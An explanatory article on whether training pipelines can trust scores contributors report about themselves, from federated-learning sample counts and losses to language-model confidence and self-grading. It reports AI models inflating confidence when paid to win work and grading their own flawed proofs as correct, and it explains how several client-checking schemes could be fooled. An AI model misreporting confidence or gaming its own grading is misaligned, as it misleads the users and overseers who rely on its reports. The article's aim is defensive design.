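# Can training pipelines trust reliability scores that contributors compute about themselves?

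## Where training pipelines use scores that contributors compute about themselves

A self-computed score is a number that a contributor to a machine learning system calculates and reports about its own contribution, such as how much data it holds or how sure it is of an answer. A training pipeline should not trust such a score if it gives the contributor influence or reward and nobody checks it. Good remedies exist, but each works only under certain conditions. A remedy that handles honest errors can be useless against a contributor that would gain from a false score.

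A contributor here is any party that supplies updates, labels, answers or judgements to a pipeline, such as a hospital, a phone, a person paid to rate chatbot replies, or a language model that grades its own work. The pipeline receives the score a contributor reports, often without access to the data or work behind it. Federated learning is designed this way. Devices or organisations, called clients, compute model updates on their own data, and a central server combines the updates without access to that data.

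### Federated averaging and the reported sample count

The standard method for combining the updates is federated averaging, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced for training on mobile phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random share of the clients. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models, giving client k the weight n_k/n, where n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total across the clients.

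These weights follow from the goal of finding the model that would do best on all the clients' data pooled together. The average loss (a measure of the model's error) on the pooled data equals the sum of each client's average loss times its share of the data, n_k/n. So if every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of the resulting models is the same as one step on the pooled data. With several local steps, the two are no longer exactly equal, and the case for the method rests on experiments. Equal weights would serve a different goal, in which a phone with ten photos counts as much as a phone with ten thousand.

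Suppose client A holds 900 examples and client B holds 100, so their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If B instead reports 8,100 examples, the total becomes 9,000, and B's weight rises to 0.9 while A's falls to 0.1. B only has to change one integer, which takes no skill or knowledge of A's data.

McMahan and colleagues left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) considered the problem that the server will probably learn the counts from the clients themselves. They trained one model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with the text split by speaker, and another to recognise handwritten digits. When every client was honest, ignoring the counts lowered accuracy. But when the counts were used, a single client with a hugely inflated count could ruin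 training, even under averaging rules built to resist outliers.

Common software still uses weights that clients report about themselves. Flower's *FedAvg*, the averaging routine in a popular federated learning framework, takes each weight from a field in the client's own metrics. The default field is the number of examples, but a developer can choose any other. NVIDIA's FLARE toolkit uses the number of training steps instead. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* (2023), the server reads the step count from the metadata attached to each client's result and assumes a weight of 1 if the count is missing. It first checks that no result is empty, but it does not check the count. Google's system design, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, has the client multiply its update by its weight before sending both. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates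 by the sum of the weights.

Trusting these scores is reasonable when one company controls the software on every device. It becomes a problem when the clients are separate organisations with their own interests, or when someone else can alter the devices.

### Why anyone wants a reliability score

Weighting contributors by reliability has a sound statistical basis. Suppose two unbiased instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors. The first reads 10, with an error variance of 1, and the second reads 14, with a variance of 4. A plain average gives 12 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first instrument alone. Inverse-variance weighting gives each reading a weight proportional to one over its variance, here 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate becomes 10.8 and its variance falls to 0.8, the lowest that any weighted average of the two can achieve.

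If the second instrument's owner falsely reports a variance of 0.25, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate moves to 13.2. Its real variance is 2.6, more than twice that of a plain average. Reliability scores improve on equal weighting when they are true, but false scores can make the result worse than using no scores at all.

Weighting by sample count is a special case of inverse-variance weighting when all clients draw the same kind of data, because the average of n independent examples has a variance proportional to 1/n. But real clients also differ in the quality of their data. A cheap or ageing sensor can produce thousands of bad examples, and a truthful count then gives them a large weight. Designers have therefore looked for scores that reflect data quality.

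### Local loss

One score that clients can compute about themselves is their own loss. *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, 2025) describes FedSRC, a system based on the observation that clients with corrupted data tend to see a higher loss when they run the shared model on that data. At the start of a round, each client tests the current model on its own data and skips the round if its loss is above a threshold, which saves it from training and uploading. The server sets the threshold by taking the median of the training losses that the previous round's participants reported and adding a multiple of their spread around that median. Each client then adjusts the threshold for the mix of classes in its own data.

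In the main tests, 30% of the clients had noisy features or wrong labels. FedSRC reached 78.0% accuracy on a handwriting dataset, compared with 74.9% for ordinary federated averaging. On a set of small images whose classes were spread evenly across clients, it reached 59.3%, compared with 54.8%. When many clients were bad, FedSRC saved up to 55% of computation and 30% of communication.

Those results hold for clients that follow the rules. Talukder and colleagues assume that an attacker may tamper with a sensor but does not control the device that does the training. Without that assumption, the scheme has two weaknesses. First, a client can ignore its own test and take part anyway, because the server never sees the result. Second, one absurd report can inflate the spread, even though it barely moves the median. If 100 clients take part and one reports a loss 100 above the median while the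 rest sit close to it, the spread is about 10. With a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold rises by about 15, and nearly everyone passes. The server adjusts the multiplier to keep participation near a target, which would correct some of this in later rounds. But it could not easily identify the attacker, because clients send their losses anonymously.

Other systems use the losses that clients report directly in setting each client's aggregation weight. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes one such system and tests it with 200 clients, 40% of which sent nearly reversed updates and under-reported their losses. The average weight of the malicious clients fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001. This is encouraging, but the method penalises misaligned updates as well as high losses, and these clients' updates were clearly misaligned. The test did not include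 the harder case of a client that under-reports its loss while sending a plausible update.

### Stated confidence and self-grading

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each copy write a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, so that confident answers would have more influence. They build on a theoretical result that debate among identical copies without such scores does not, on average, raise the chance of a right answer. Adding the scores helps only if more confident answers are right more often. Untrained models tend to state high confidence even when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues first trained theirs on questions with known answers to state confidence that matched their accuracy and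 to take account of the other copies' confidence.

The gains over a simple majority vote were uneven. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 29.0% to 35.2% on a set of very hard science questions, but stayed flat, at 68.6% and 68.5%, on a test of everyday common sense. It was reasonable to give the scores weight here because they were checked against an answer key during training, so the result does not support trusting a model's confidence scores without such a check.

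A model may also grade its own output during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn high rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked a model to write a mathematical proof and then assess it. The model tended to declare its proof correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. The training reward therefore gives a weight of 0.76 to the verifier's score for the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model gives it a well-argued score of zero, but nothing if the model calls it perfect. After training, the model keeps revising a proof until it gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts.

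A model that grades itself can also write the grading criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes training in which a model drafts a list of criteria, answers the question, and receives part of its reward for meeting those criteria. The paper warns that the model could write a few trivial criteria that any answer would satisfy.

### Mistaken, self-interested and malicious contributors

A self-computed score can be wrong because the contributor is mistaken about its own reliability, or because it reports something other than what it believes. A rater who is right 60% of the time may sincerely believe the figure is 90%, or may know it is 60% and report 90% anyway. The pipeline receives 90% in both cases.

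A contributor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A perfectly calibrated contributor can still give scores that don't help tell its good answers from its bad ones, for example by writing 70% beside every answer when it is right 70% of the time overall. Calibrated private beliefs also don't guarantee calibrated reports. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true odds on each task and gave it an incentive to win the work. It still signalled high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

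The right safeguard depends on the kind of contributor reporting the score. Some contributors are honest but mistaken, and if their error is consistent, the pipeline can measure it and correct for it. Self-interested contributors report whatever serves them best. Correction fails with them because if the pipeline subtracts twenty points from every stated confidence, they will add twenty. Changing the payoff so that accurate reports serve them best can work. Malicious contributors want to do damage, or want something the designer has not thought of, so no reward can be relied on to make them report accurately. The pipeline has to protect against them by limiting how much any one contributor can change the result.

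This division adapts an older one from distributed computing. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorts the computers in a shared service into altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when they would gain by cheating, rational ones, which deviate when they gain by it, and Byzantine ones, which may do anything because they are broken or hostile. For self-computed scores, it helps to separate honest error from sabotage, since an overconfident rater is much easier to fix than a saboteur, although a sensor that sends pure noise can be treated as hostile.

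Treating every self-interested party as Byzantine does not work, because protection against Byzantine behaviour needs a limit on how many contributors misbehave. Aiyer and colleagues assume slightly under a third, but they point out that no such limit is believable when every participant could gain by deviating. For example, if all the hospitals in a network benefit from overstating their patient numbers, the median hospital overstates too.

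For design purposes, a model in training belongs with the self-interested contributors, even if it wants nothing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so if inflated self-scores earn reward, the model will drift towards them. Not every inflated score comes from incentives, however. The behaviour that Shao and colleagues saw could equally come from a model that was bad at finding its own errors.

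A rule is incentive compatible if reporting one's private belief is a best choice under it. Under some rules, this is true whatever the other contributors do. Under others, it is true only if the other contributors are honest too. This much weaker guarantee makes honesty an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single participant gains by changing its own. A rule can also have an equilibrium in which nobody tells the truth. Driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France are both equilibria, and the stability of each doesn't determine which one a new group of drivers will settle on. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants will follow the protocol if it forms an equilibrium, and that they will not collude. A designer who relies on the same guarantee has to be able to defend both assumptions.

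## Does the score give its author a reason to misreport?

Before choosing a remedy, a designer should find out whether a contributor gains anything from a false score. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the report change what its author gets, such as weight in the result, money, selection for the next round or continued use?
2. Does the author want the combined result to be good?
3. Can anyone check the report?
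4. Does the author know the true value?

A self-report is harmless when the author knows the true value and has no reason to hide it. The author may have no reason because the report doesn't affect anything they care about, as when a server records sample counts but gives every client equal weight. The author may also share the pipeline's goal, or there may be a check that would leave the author worse off for lying. If the author doesn't know the true value, even a sincere report can be badly wrong, and removing the reasons to lie won't fix it.

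A contributor that sincerely wants a good model can still have a reason to misreport. A children's hospital in a network of general hospitals, for example, may want a model that is good for children. If it overstates its patient count, the shared model moves towards its own patients, so it gains from the lie without wishing anyone harm. To have no such reason, a score's author must want the result to be good by the pipeline's own measure. Selection also counts as a reward, since a contributor just below a cutoff gains by inflating its score enough to pass.

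Checks deter misreporting only if the penalty for being flagged is large enough. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) show that the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the rates at which checks flag cheats and honest contributors. Suppose cheating earns 10, and the checks flag 30% of cheats and 10% of honest contributors. The penalty must then be more than 10/(0.3 − 0.1) = 50. At that level, an honest contributor loses about 5 on average to false alarms, which may be enough to make it leave. If the checks flag both groups equally often, no penalty is large enough.

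Many published reward schemes give clients a reason to misreport. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) reviews schemes that pay clients according to their own reports of data held, bandwidth, accuracy, loss or cost. It concludes that a self-interested client does best by reporting the best possible outcome and skipping the resource-intensive training, whatever the other clients do (a dominant strategy). This assumes that the client cares about the payment and not about the model.

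Misreporting can also harm the contributor who does it. *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a system in which institutions report their own compliance scores. A high score gives an institution more weight and lets it add less of the random noise that hides individual patients' data. An institution that deserves 0.3 but reports 1.0 weakens the protection of its own data and uses up more of a privacy budget that all the institutions share. The paper calls the problem partly self-limiting, but this seems a weak deterrent, because much of the harm falls on patients and the other institutions.

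### One large number among ten clients

When federated averaging weights clients by the sample counts they report, a client can greatly increase its weight by lying. Suppose ten clients each hold 100 examples, so each deserves 10% of the weight. If nine report 100 and one reports 10,000, the total is 10,900. The client that lied gets 10,000/10,900, or 92%, of the weight, and the other nine get less than 1% each.

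In general, a client that reports r gets r/(r + S) of the total weight, where S is the sum of the other clients' reports. Here S is 900, so a report of 900 gets half the weight and a report of 89,100 gets 99%. The share always rises with r and approaches 1, so the formula gives the client no reason to limit how much it exaggerates, although the server can cap the counts it accepts.

One client's lie also gives the others a reason to lie. If a second client reports 10,000 examples, the two liars each get 48% of the weight and the eight honest clients share the remaining 4%. If all ten multiply their counts by 100, each weight returns to 10%, but an honest newcomer with 100 examples would have almost no influence.

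Much smaller lies do measurable damage. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One client reported three times its real number of training examples. If all ten clients in a round held the same amount of data, that would raise its share of the weight in the average from 10% to 25%. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell by 2.6% under federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.8% under three more elaborate algorithms. The clients held different mixes of images, so giving one of them extra weight pulled the model away from the overall mix.

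A client that wanted the best shared model would have no reason to misreport its score. But a client has a clear motive if it is paid according to the weight its contribution gets, or if it cares mainly about how well the model works on its own data. The experiment measured the harm to the shared model but not the benefit to a client that misreports, so it doesn't show how many real clients would want to.

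### The Confidence Game

A contributor that deals with the same user repeatedly has a reputation to lose, which might keep its scores honest. Arghal and colleagues studied this question with a model called the Confidence Game. A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an AI agent, which may fail. The agent sees its true chance of success and then reports high or low confidence. It collects its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

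In the experiments, a finished task was worth 1.00 to the user, doing it herself cost her 0.50 in effort, and the agent's fee was 0.10. The agent had an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Doing the work herself would net the user 0.50, so after the fee, delegating was better for her only when the agent's chance of success was above 60%. She therefore wanted to delegate only the easy tasks, while the agent earned a fee on every task it received.

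The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it will find her tasks easy. She revises her beliefs about both as reports and results come in. Suppose she starts out believing that every agent reports honestly. She delegates after each high report, and if the agent fails she blames bad luck, since an honest agent also fails on 15% of easy tasks. A strategic agent with a hard task can then report high confidence and collect the fee without losing her trust, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

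Concern for reputation only partly restrains the agent. Suppose a user delegates a task only when the agent reports high confidence. If her trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent reports high confidence on every task, however much it values future work. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that cares enough about the next fee misreports on only some of the hard tasks. The more she trusts the agent, the more misreporting she will tolerate.

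An agent can also protect its record by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never learns whether the agent would have failed. In theory, an agent can even benefit from reporting low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. Any pipeline that checks only the answers it accepts has the same gap. Its records contain no evidence on whether the low scores were accurate, and a contributor can keep its expected failures out of those records by giving them low scores.

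### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. They varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the current fee across 100 combinations and collected about 4,000 reports. The model reported high confidence 56% of the time on tasks it would probably fail, the figure given earlier, and 98% of the time on easy tasks, so nearly all the misreporting was upward.

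The model misreported less often than an agent that played the game perfectly would have. In situations where the equilibrium calls for reporting high confidence on every hard task, the model did so on 72% of them. This seems to be because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average.

The rate of misreporting ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least misreporting. Even that version told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its signal need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model will misreport when someone spells out the incentive and gives it permission, but much weaker evidence that it would do so without such instructions.

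A second experiment used real multiple-choice maths questions, so the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question once under a plain prompt and once as an agent in the game. Its overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, doubled from 0.096 under the plain prompt to 0.192 in the game. Its confidence rose by about 3.5 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 6.1 points, from 72.6% to 66.5%. Most of the increase in overconfidence therefore came from worse answers, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell in the game.

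More importantly, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well in the game. Its average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones under the plain prompt, but only 0.139 higher in the game. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time under the plain prompt and 74.0% in the game.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the user would lose to misreporting. They measured the loss against the gain from delegation, which is how much better off she would be with an honest agent than working alone. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of that gain. A user who knew how the agent behaved could avoid some of this loss, but 71% of it would remain.

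Being wary of an agent's reports only partly protects the user. Suppose 80% of the agent's tasks are easy. If it reports honestly, the user delegates the easy ones and does the rest herself, which nets her 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 per task, compared with 0.50 if she works alone. If it reports high confidence on everything, her best choice is still to delegate everything, because 71% of the tasks will succeed, but she nets only 0.61. Her gain over working alone falls from 0.20 to 0.11 even if she knows the agent is lying, because she can't tell from identical reports which tasks to keep.

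The 68% figure needs some caution because it covers only two rounds, with one model playing a strategic, high-ability agent. The researchers measured reports only in the first round and assumed that a strategic agent would always claim high confidence in the second, which accounts for two-thirds of the loss. When they told the model that it had low ability, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often, so the calculation probably overstates the loss from weaker agents. The proof that honest reporting is not an equilibrium also covers only the two-round game.

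### Confidence that rises with nothing to gain

Confidence can also rise when nobody benefits from it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of multi-agent debates, typically with three, five or seven models and at most five rounds. Each model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer, and the others could see it. In the standard set-up, a moderator settled any remaining disagreement using only the answers and explanations, so a high score did not help a model win.

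Average confidence still rose, by 5.54 points to 93.1 in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points to 89.3 in those that ended with a wrong one. The starting averages were therefore roughly 88 and 79, so the gap between right and wrong discussions shrank from nearly nine points to less than four. Confidence had more room to rise in the wrong discussions, which may partly explain the larger increase, but the scores were still less useful after the discussion than before it. Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide which model to trust or when to stop.

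An earlier experiment also kept the ratings private. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs and rate their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average rating rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended above 75%, although only one could win. When the researchers matched models against identical copies and told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

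Prasad and Nguyen also ran a version in which each model could see its opponent's ratings. The average starting rating was 63.5%, almost the same as the 64.1% in the equivalent private debates. If the models had been inflating their ratings to impress or intimidate, the ratings should have changed when opponents could see them. The high ratings look like honest error, at least in those older models.

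Comparing the same contributor's scores under different rewards helps separate honest error from strategy, because only strategic misreporting should change much with the reward. In the maths experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model was already overconfident by 0.096 before the game began. Training on questions with known answers might correct that overconfidence, but it would not remove the reason the game then gave the model to inflate its score.

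### Spurious precision in meta-analysis

Scientists have the same problem in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many published studies into one estimate. It usually uses inverse-variance weighting, so a study with a smaller standard error counts for more. But each study's researchers calculate its standard error themselves. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, point out that the figure often depends on choices the researchers make. In a study of pupils' progress over several years, for example, they must decide whether to treat pupils who share a teacher, a class or a school as related observations, and each choice gives a different standard error.

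Researchers who want a statistically significant result have a reason to prefer a small standard error, because the usual standard requires an estimate at least 1.96 times its standard error. Suppose the true effect is zero and two studies find +1 and −1, each with a standard error of 1, so the average is 0. If the first team finds a method that shrinks its standard error to 0.51, its result becomes significant and its weight rises almost fourfold. The weighted average moves to 0.59, even though neither estimate has changed.

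The bias arises because the team adjusted its standard error in response to its estimate. Standard errors that are too small for unrelated reasons make the average less precise but do not push it in one direction. In simulations by Irsova and colleagues, even modest manipulation of standard errors sometimes made standard weighted methods less accurate than an unweighted mean. These methods included some designed to correct for the selective publication of significant results.

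Irsova and colleagues' remedy replaces the reported variance with the part of it that sample size can predict, because collecting more data is usually harder than finding a formula that gives a smaller variance. They applied it to 239 meta-analyses, largely from economics, in which sample size strongly predicted the reported variance. In 71% of them, the remedy gave an estimate closer to zero than a standard correction method did. An estimate closer to zero isn't always more accurate. A smaller set of psychology studies offers a more direct test, because several laboratories later repeated the original experiments. There the remedy reduced the bias in 75% of the cases where its conditions held.

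The researchers who shrank their standard errors probably wanted a significant result, and the extra weight in meta-analysis was a side effect. A designer who asks what authors gain from a report should therefore include rewards from outside the pipeline, such as publication, a contract or a place on a leaderboard. Sample size is more trustworthy than the standard error in a meta-analysis because it is hard to change, but in federated averaging it is an unchecked integer that a client can easily change. How far to trust a score therefore depends on how hard it is to falsify in the system that uses it.

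### Signs of misreporting in the logs

Logs can show when a self-computed score has started to go wrong, although they rarely prove intent. One sign is a change in the distribution of scores. In the maths experiment, only 10% of the model's confidence scores were round tenths, such as 0.8 or 0.9, under the plain prompt. In the game, 94% were round tenths, and 56% of all scores were exactly 1.0. Some honest contributors also prefer round numbers, so a sudden change in how one contributor scores is more informative than a steady preference. Scores that bunch just above a cutoff are also suspicious.

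A shrinking gap between confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong ones is more serious, because the score becomes less useful for telling them apart. Honest drift also shrinks the gap, as the group discussions showed. To measure the gap, the pipeline needs the outcomes of some tasks, which should include tasks it would normally have rejected. Otherwise, the measurement will miss failures to which the contributor gave low scores.

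Kim and colleagues suggest comparing logs from before and after a change in rewards, audits or the information that contributors receive. If stricter audits lower the reported metric slightly while the real quality of the result improves a lot, contributors were probably gaming the old rules. The comparison is only as reliable as the measure of real quality, and it can mislead if the data or the mix of contributors changed at the same time. Kim and colleagues also recommend watching for groups of clients whose anomalies occur together, which may be a sign of collusion.

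In federated learning, the server can check a client's reported data count against its model update. A client with more data takes more training steps in each pass, so the total change in its model, divided by the learning rate and the average gradient, gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. Wu and colleagues refine this estimate with an adjustment factor and compare the factor with values that the server has learned to expect. In their tests, which covered a client that tripled its count, this kept accuracy nearly as high as when every client was honest. But the client calculates the factor itself and sends it with the gradient, so a more careful liar could try to falsify the count, the factor and the gradient so that they agree.

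## Measuring reliability independently instead of accepting the report

If a contributor gains from a false score, the most direct remedy is for the pipeline to measure reliability itself. This works only if the contributor controls none of the inputs to the measurement, but in several published schemes one number in the formula still comes from the client. To measure reliability, the server usually has to see each client's update separately, which can expose private data. The server also needs a standard to measure against, and honest but unusual data can score badly on it.

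### Testing an update on data the server holds

The server keeps a small test set that no client can change. When an update arrives, the server measures the current model's loss on the test set, applies the update to a copy of the model and measures the copy's loss. The drop in loss is the client's score, whatever the client reports about its data.

With 100 clients and 1,000 test examples, testing each client's update takes about 100,000 extra predictions a round, which is little computation for a small model but a lot for a large one. The privacy problem is harder to avoid. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that updates can leak information about the data behind them. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot test them individually.

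An honest client can also score badly on the test. Suppose a children's hospital sends an update that lowers the loss on children's scans by 0.20 and raises it on adults' scans by 0.02. If 5% of the test scans are of children, the average loss rises by 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.009, and the update looks harmful. If 20% are of children, the average loss falls by 0.024. The break-even share is about 9%, so whether the hospital counts as a good contributor depends on the test data the server chooses.

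One answer is for the server to hold test data from every client. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) gives the server a random 0.5% of each client's training data as trusted samples. In the paper's setting, each client communicates only once, sending a processed or synthetic version of its dataset. The server then looks for weights for the clients that produce a model that is accurate on the trusted samples and treats two demographic groups alike.

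In an idealised test with five clients, three sent biased data. The server gave those three a weight of zero and the other two 0.5 each. A rival method that favours clients with losses near the median gave the biased clients 0.31 each, because they were the majority. In a more realistic test, the model predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. With three biased clients, the defence reduced the gap between racial groups in predicted pass rates from 31 percentage points to 4, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.7%.

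The trusted sample in the bar exam test was only about 17 records per client. But collecting it requires real records to leave the client, which federated learning exists to prevent, and Wu, Curtis and Robinson acknowledge that a server may not be able to get them. The sample must also be random, because a client that picked its own records could choose ones that make its data look better than it is, and the score would again depend on a self-report.

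### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

*FLTrust* (2020) popularised using trusted data to score clients' updates. In each round, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset to produce a reference update. It scores each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The server sets negative scores to zero, rescales every update to the length of the reference, and averages the updates using the scores as weights. Clients with similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 would get weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A client gains no influence by sending a huge update or claiming to have more data.

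In tests on six datasets, the method withstood attacks when a large share of the clients were malicious, including attacks adapted to the method. The resulting models were as good as those from federated averaging with no attack. The method adds little computation, with one short training run per round and one comparison per client, but the server must again have access to every update.

Unusual data can do worse here than in a loss test. If a clinic treats a disease that is missing from the server's dataset, its update may be at right angles to the reference and so get no weight, however accurate the clinic's records are.

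### Contribution scores under secure aggregation

A leave-one-out score measures how much worse the combined model performs without one client's update. If two hospitals hold nearly the same data, removing either one changes little, so both score close to zero even if their data is essential. The Shapley value, from game theory, fixes this by averaging what a client adds to every possible group of the others. Ten clients require evaluating 1,024 groups, and thirty require more than a billion. Both scores can favour a client whose data nobody else has, but only if the test set contains enough similar examples.

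*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further problem, which secure aggregation creates. The server sees only the starting model and the combined model, so only the client can subtract its own update from the combined model. Each client must therefore compute its own leave-one-out score.

In their alternative, Everybody-Else, clients measure each other. Each client reports how much better the combined model performs than a model with only that client's update, and how much better a model without that client's update performs than the starting model. A client's score comes from the other clients' reports, rescaled so that the scores add up to the value of the combined model.

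The paper gives an example in which client A adds nothing, B adds 1 and C adds 2. Their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2, but their Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A receives a quarter of the reward despite adding nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this to stop clients from scoring themselves.

Clients can still deflate one another's scores, and the rescaling means that a client can raise its own score by doing so. If C falsely reports zero for both of its measurements, A's score falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.75 before rescaling, while C's stays at 1.25. Rescaling the total back to 3 then raises C's score to 1.5, a gain of 20%. In an experiment with six clients, a single client contributed between 13% and 31% of each other client's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest anomaly detection or taking the median of the reports as a defence.

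When clients report honestly, the method is accurate and needs little computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of clients. With nine clients and four image datasets, its rankings correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with those from an approximate Shapley value, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. But every client needs a copy of the test set, so a dishonest one could train on it. The paper rules this out by assuming that clients train honestly, cheat only when reporting scores, and do not collude.

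### Inferring the amount of data from the update

FedDua, the system that Wu and colleagues built to check reported data counts against model updates, prevented nearly all the loss of accuracy when one client tripled its count. However, the client supplies two of the numbers in FedDua's estimate of the training steps:

steps = change in model / (learning rate × average gradient × α)

The server can measure the change in the model and knows the learning rate, but the client computes the average gradient and the correction factor α. Suppose each quantity is a single number, and the change is 6, the learning rate is 0.1, the average gradient is 2 and α is 1. The estimate is then 30 steps, or 960 examples at 32 per step. If the client reports a third of its true average gradient, the estimate rises to 90 steps, or 2,880 examples.

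The server compares α with the expected range it has learned, but α hasn't changed. It could also compare the gradient with those of other clients, although honest clients' gradients also differ when their data differ. Wu and colleagues tested a client that falsified only its count, so their results don't show how well FedDua would work against this client.

A client can even pass the check without falsifying any of these numbers. If it adds two copies of every record to its data, its training takes three times as many steps, and the server correctly infers three times as many examples. FedDua measures how much training a client did, which matches the amount of distinct data only if the client hasn't repeated any.

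### Reputation schemes and the source of each input

Reputation schemes combine several signals, often over many rounds, so it is easy to miss that one is a self-report. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) scores clients on their behaviour during training. *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) is designed for hospitals that identify kidney stones from endoscope images, which are often blurred or badly lit.

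| Scheme | Input to the client's weight | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Similarity to the client's own earlier updates | Server |
| FLARE | Distance from the round's average update | Server |
| FLARE | Participation and regularity of response times | Server |
| FLARE | Number of examples | Client |
| FedAgain | Current model's error on the client's own data | Client |
| FedAgain | How far the client's training moved the model | Server |

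In FLARE, the server computes the whole reputation score, from 0 to 1, but then multiplies it by the number of examples the client holds. The server can't see the data, so it has to take that number from the client. A client with a reputation of 0.5 that claims 100 times its real count gets 50 times the weight of an honest client with a perfect reputation and the same amount of data. FLARE also limits the size of each update, but this doesn't limit the count. Dropping or capping the count would prevent this. The attacks that Younesi and colleagues describe in their tests corrupt the data or the update but don't change the count.

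To be fair to unusual clients, FLARE lowers their weight gradually and lets them recover. A client with rare but stable data also scores well on similarity to its own past, but it still loses points for being far from the average. A hospital with an erratic internet connection loses points for its response times. If the combined score falls below half the current threshold, FLARE excludes the client from the round.

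FedAgain relies much more on what the client reports. Its trust score is 1/(E × D + 0.001), where E is the error the client reports and D is how far the client's training moved the model. In an example from the paper, one client has E = 0.25 and D = 0.8, and another has E = 0.5 and D = 0.6. Their trust scores are about 5.0 and 3.3, so the second client gets 40% of the weight. If the second client reported an error of zero instead, its trust score would rise to 1,000 and it would get 99.5% of the weight.

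Measuring the error independently would not fully fix the formula. A client that does no training and returns the model unchanged has D = 0, so it also gets a trust score of 1,000. It would receive nearly all the weight, and learning would almost stop.

### Paying strangers for measured improvement

Some projects now pay anyone with the hardware to help train language models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which scores these contributors, called peers, without asking them how much work they did. The team used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens.

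In each round, a scoring computer called a validator picks five peers at random. It applies a scaled-down version of each peer's update and measures the drop in loss on random training data. These drops vary widely between rounds, even for a peer that doesn't change its methods, so the validator uses only their order. It feeds this ranking into a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which builds a steadier estimate over time.

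A peer could do well on this test by copying someone else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of the data and checks whether the peer's update helps more on that portion than on random data. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. The final score is this average multiplied by the rating. A copier's average stays near zero, so its final score does too.

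The 15 highest-scoring peers get equal weight in the shared model, and the rest get none. Pay is proportional to the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score, so a peer with twice the gap earns four times as much. This gives someone with ten processors a reason to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

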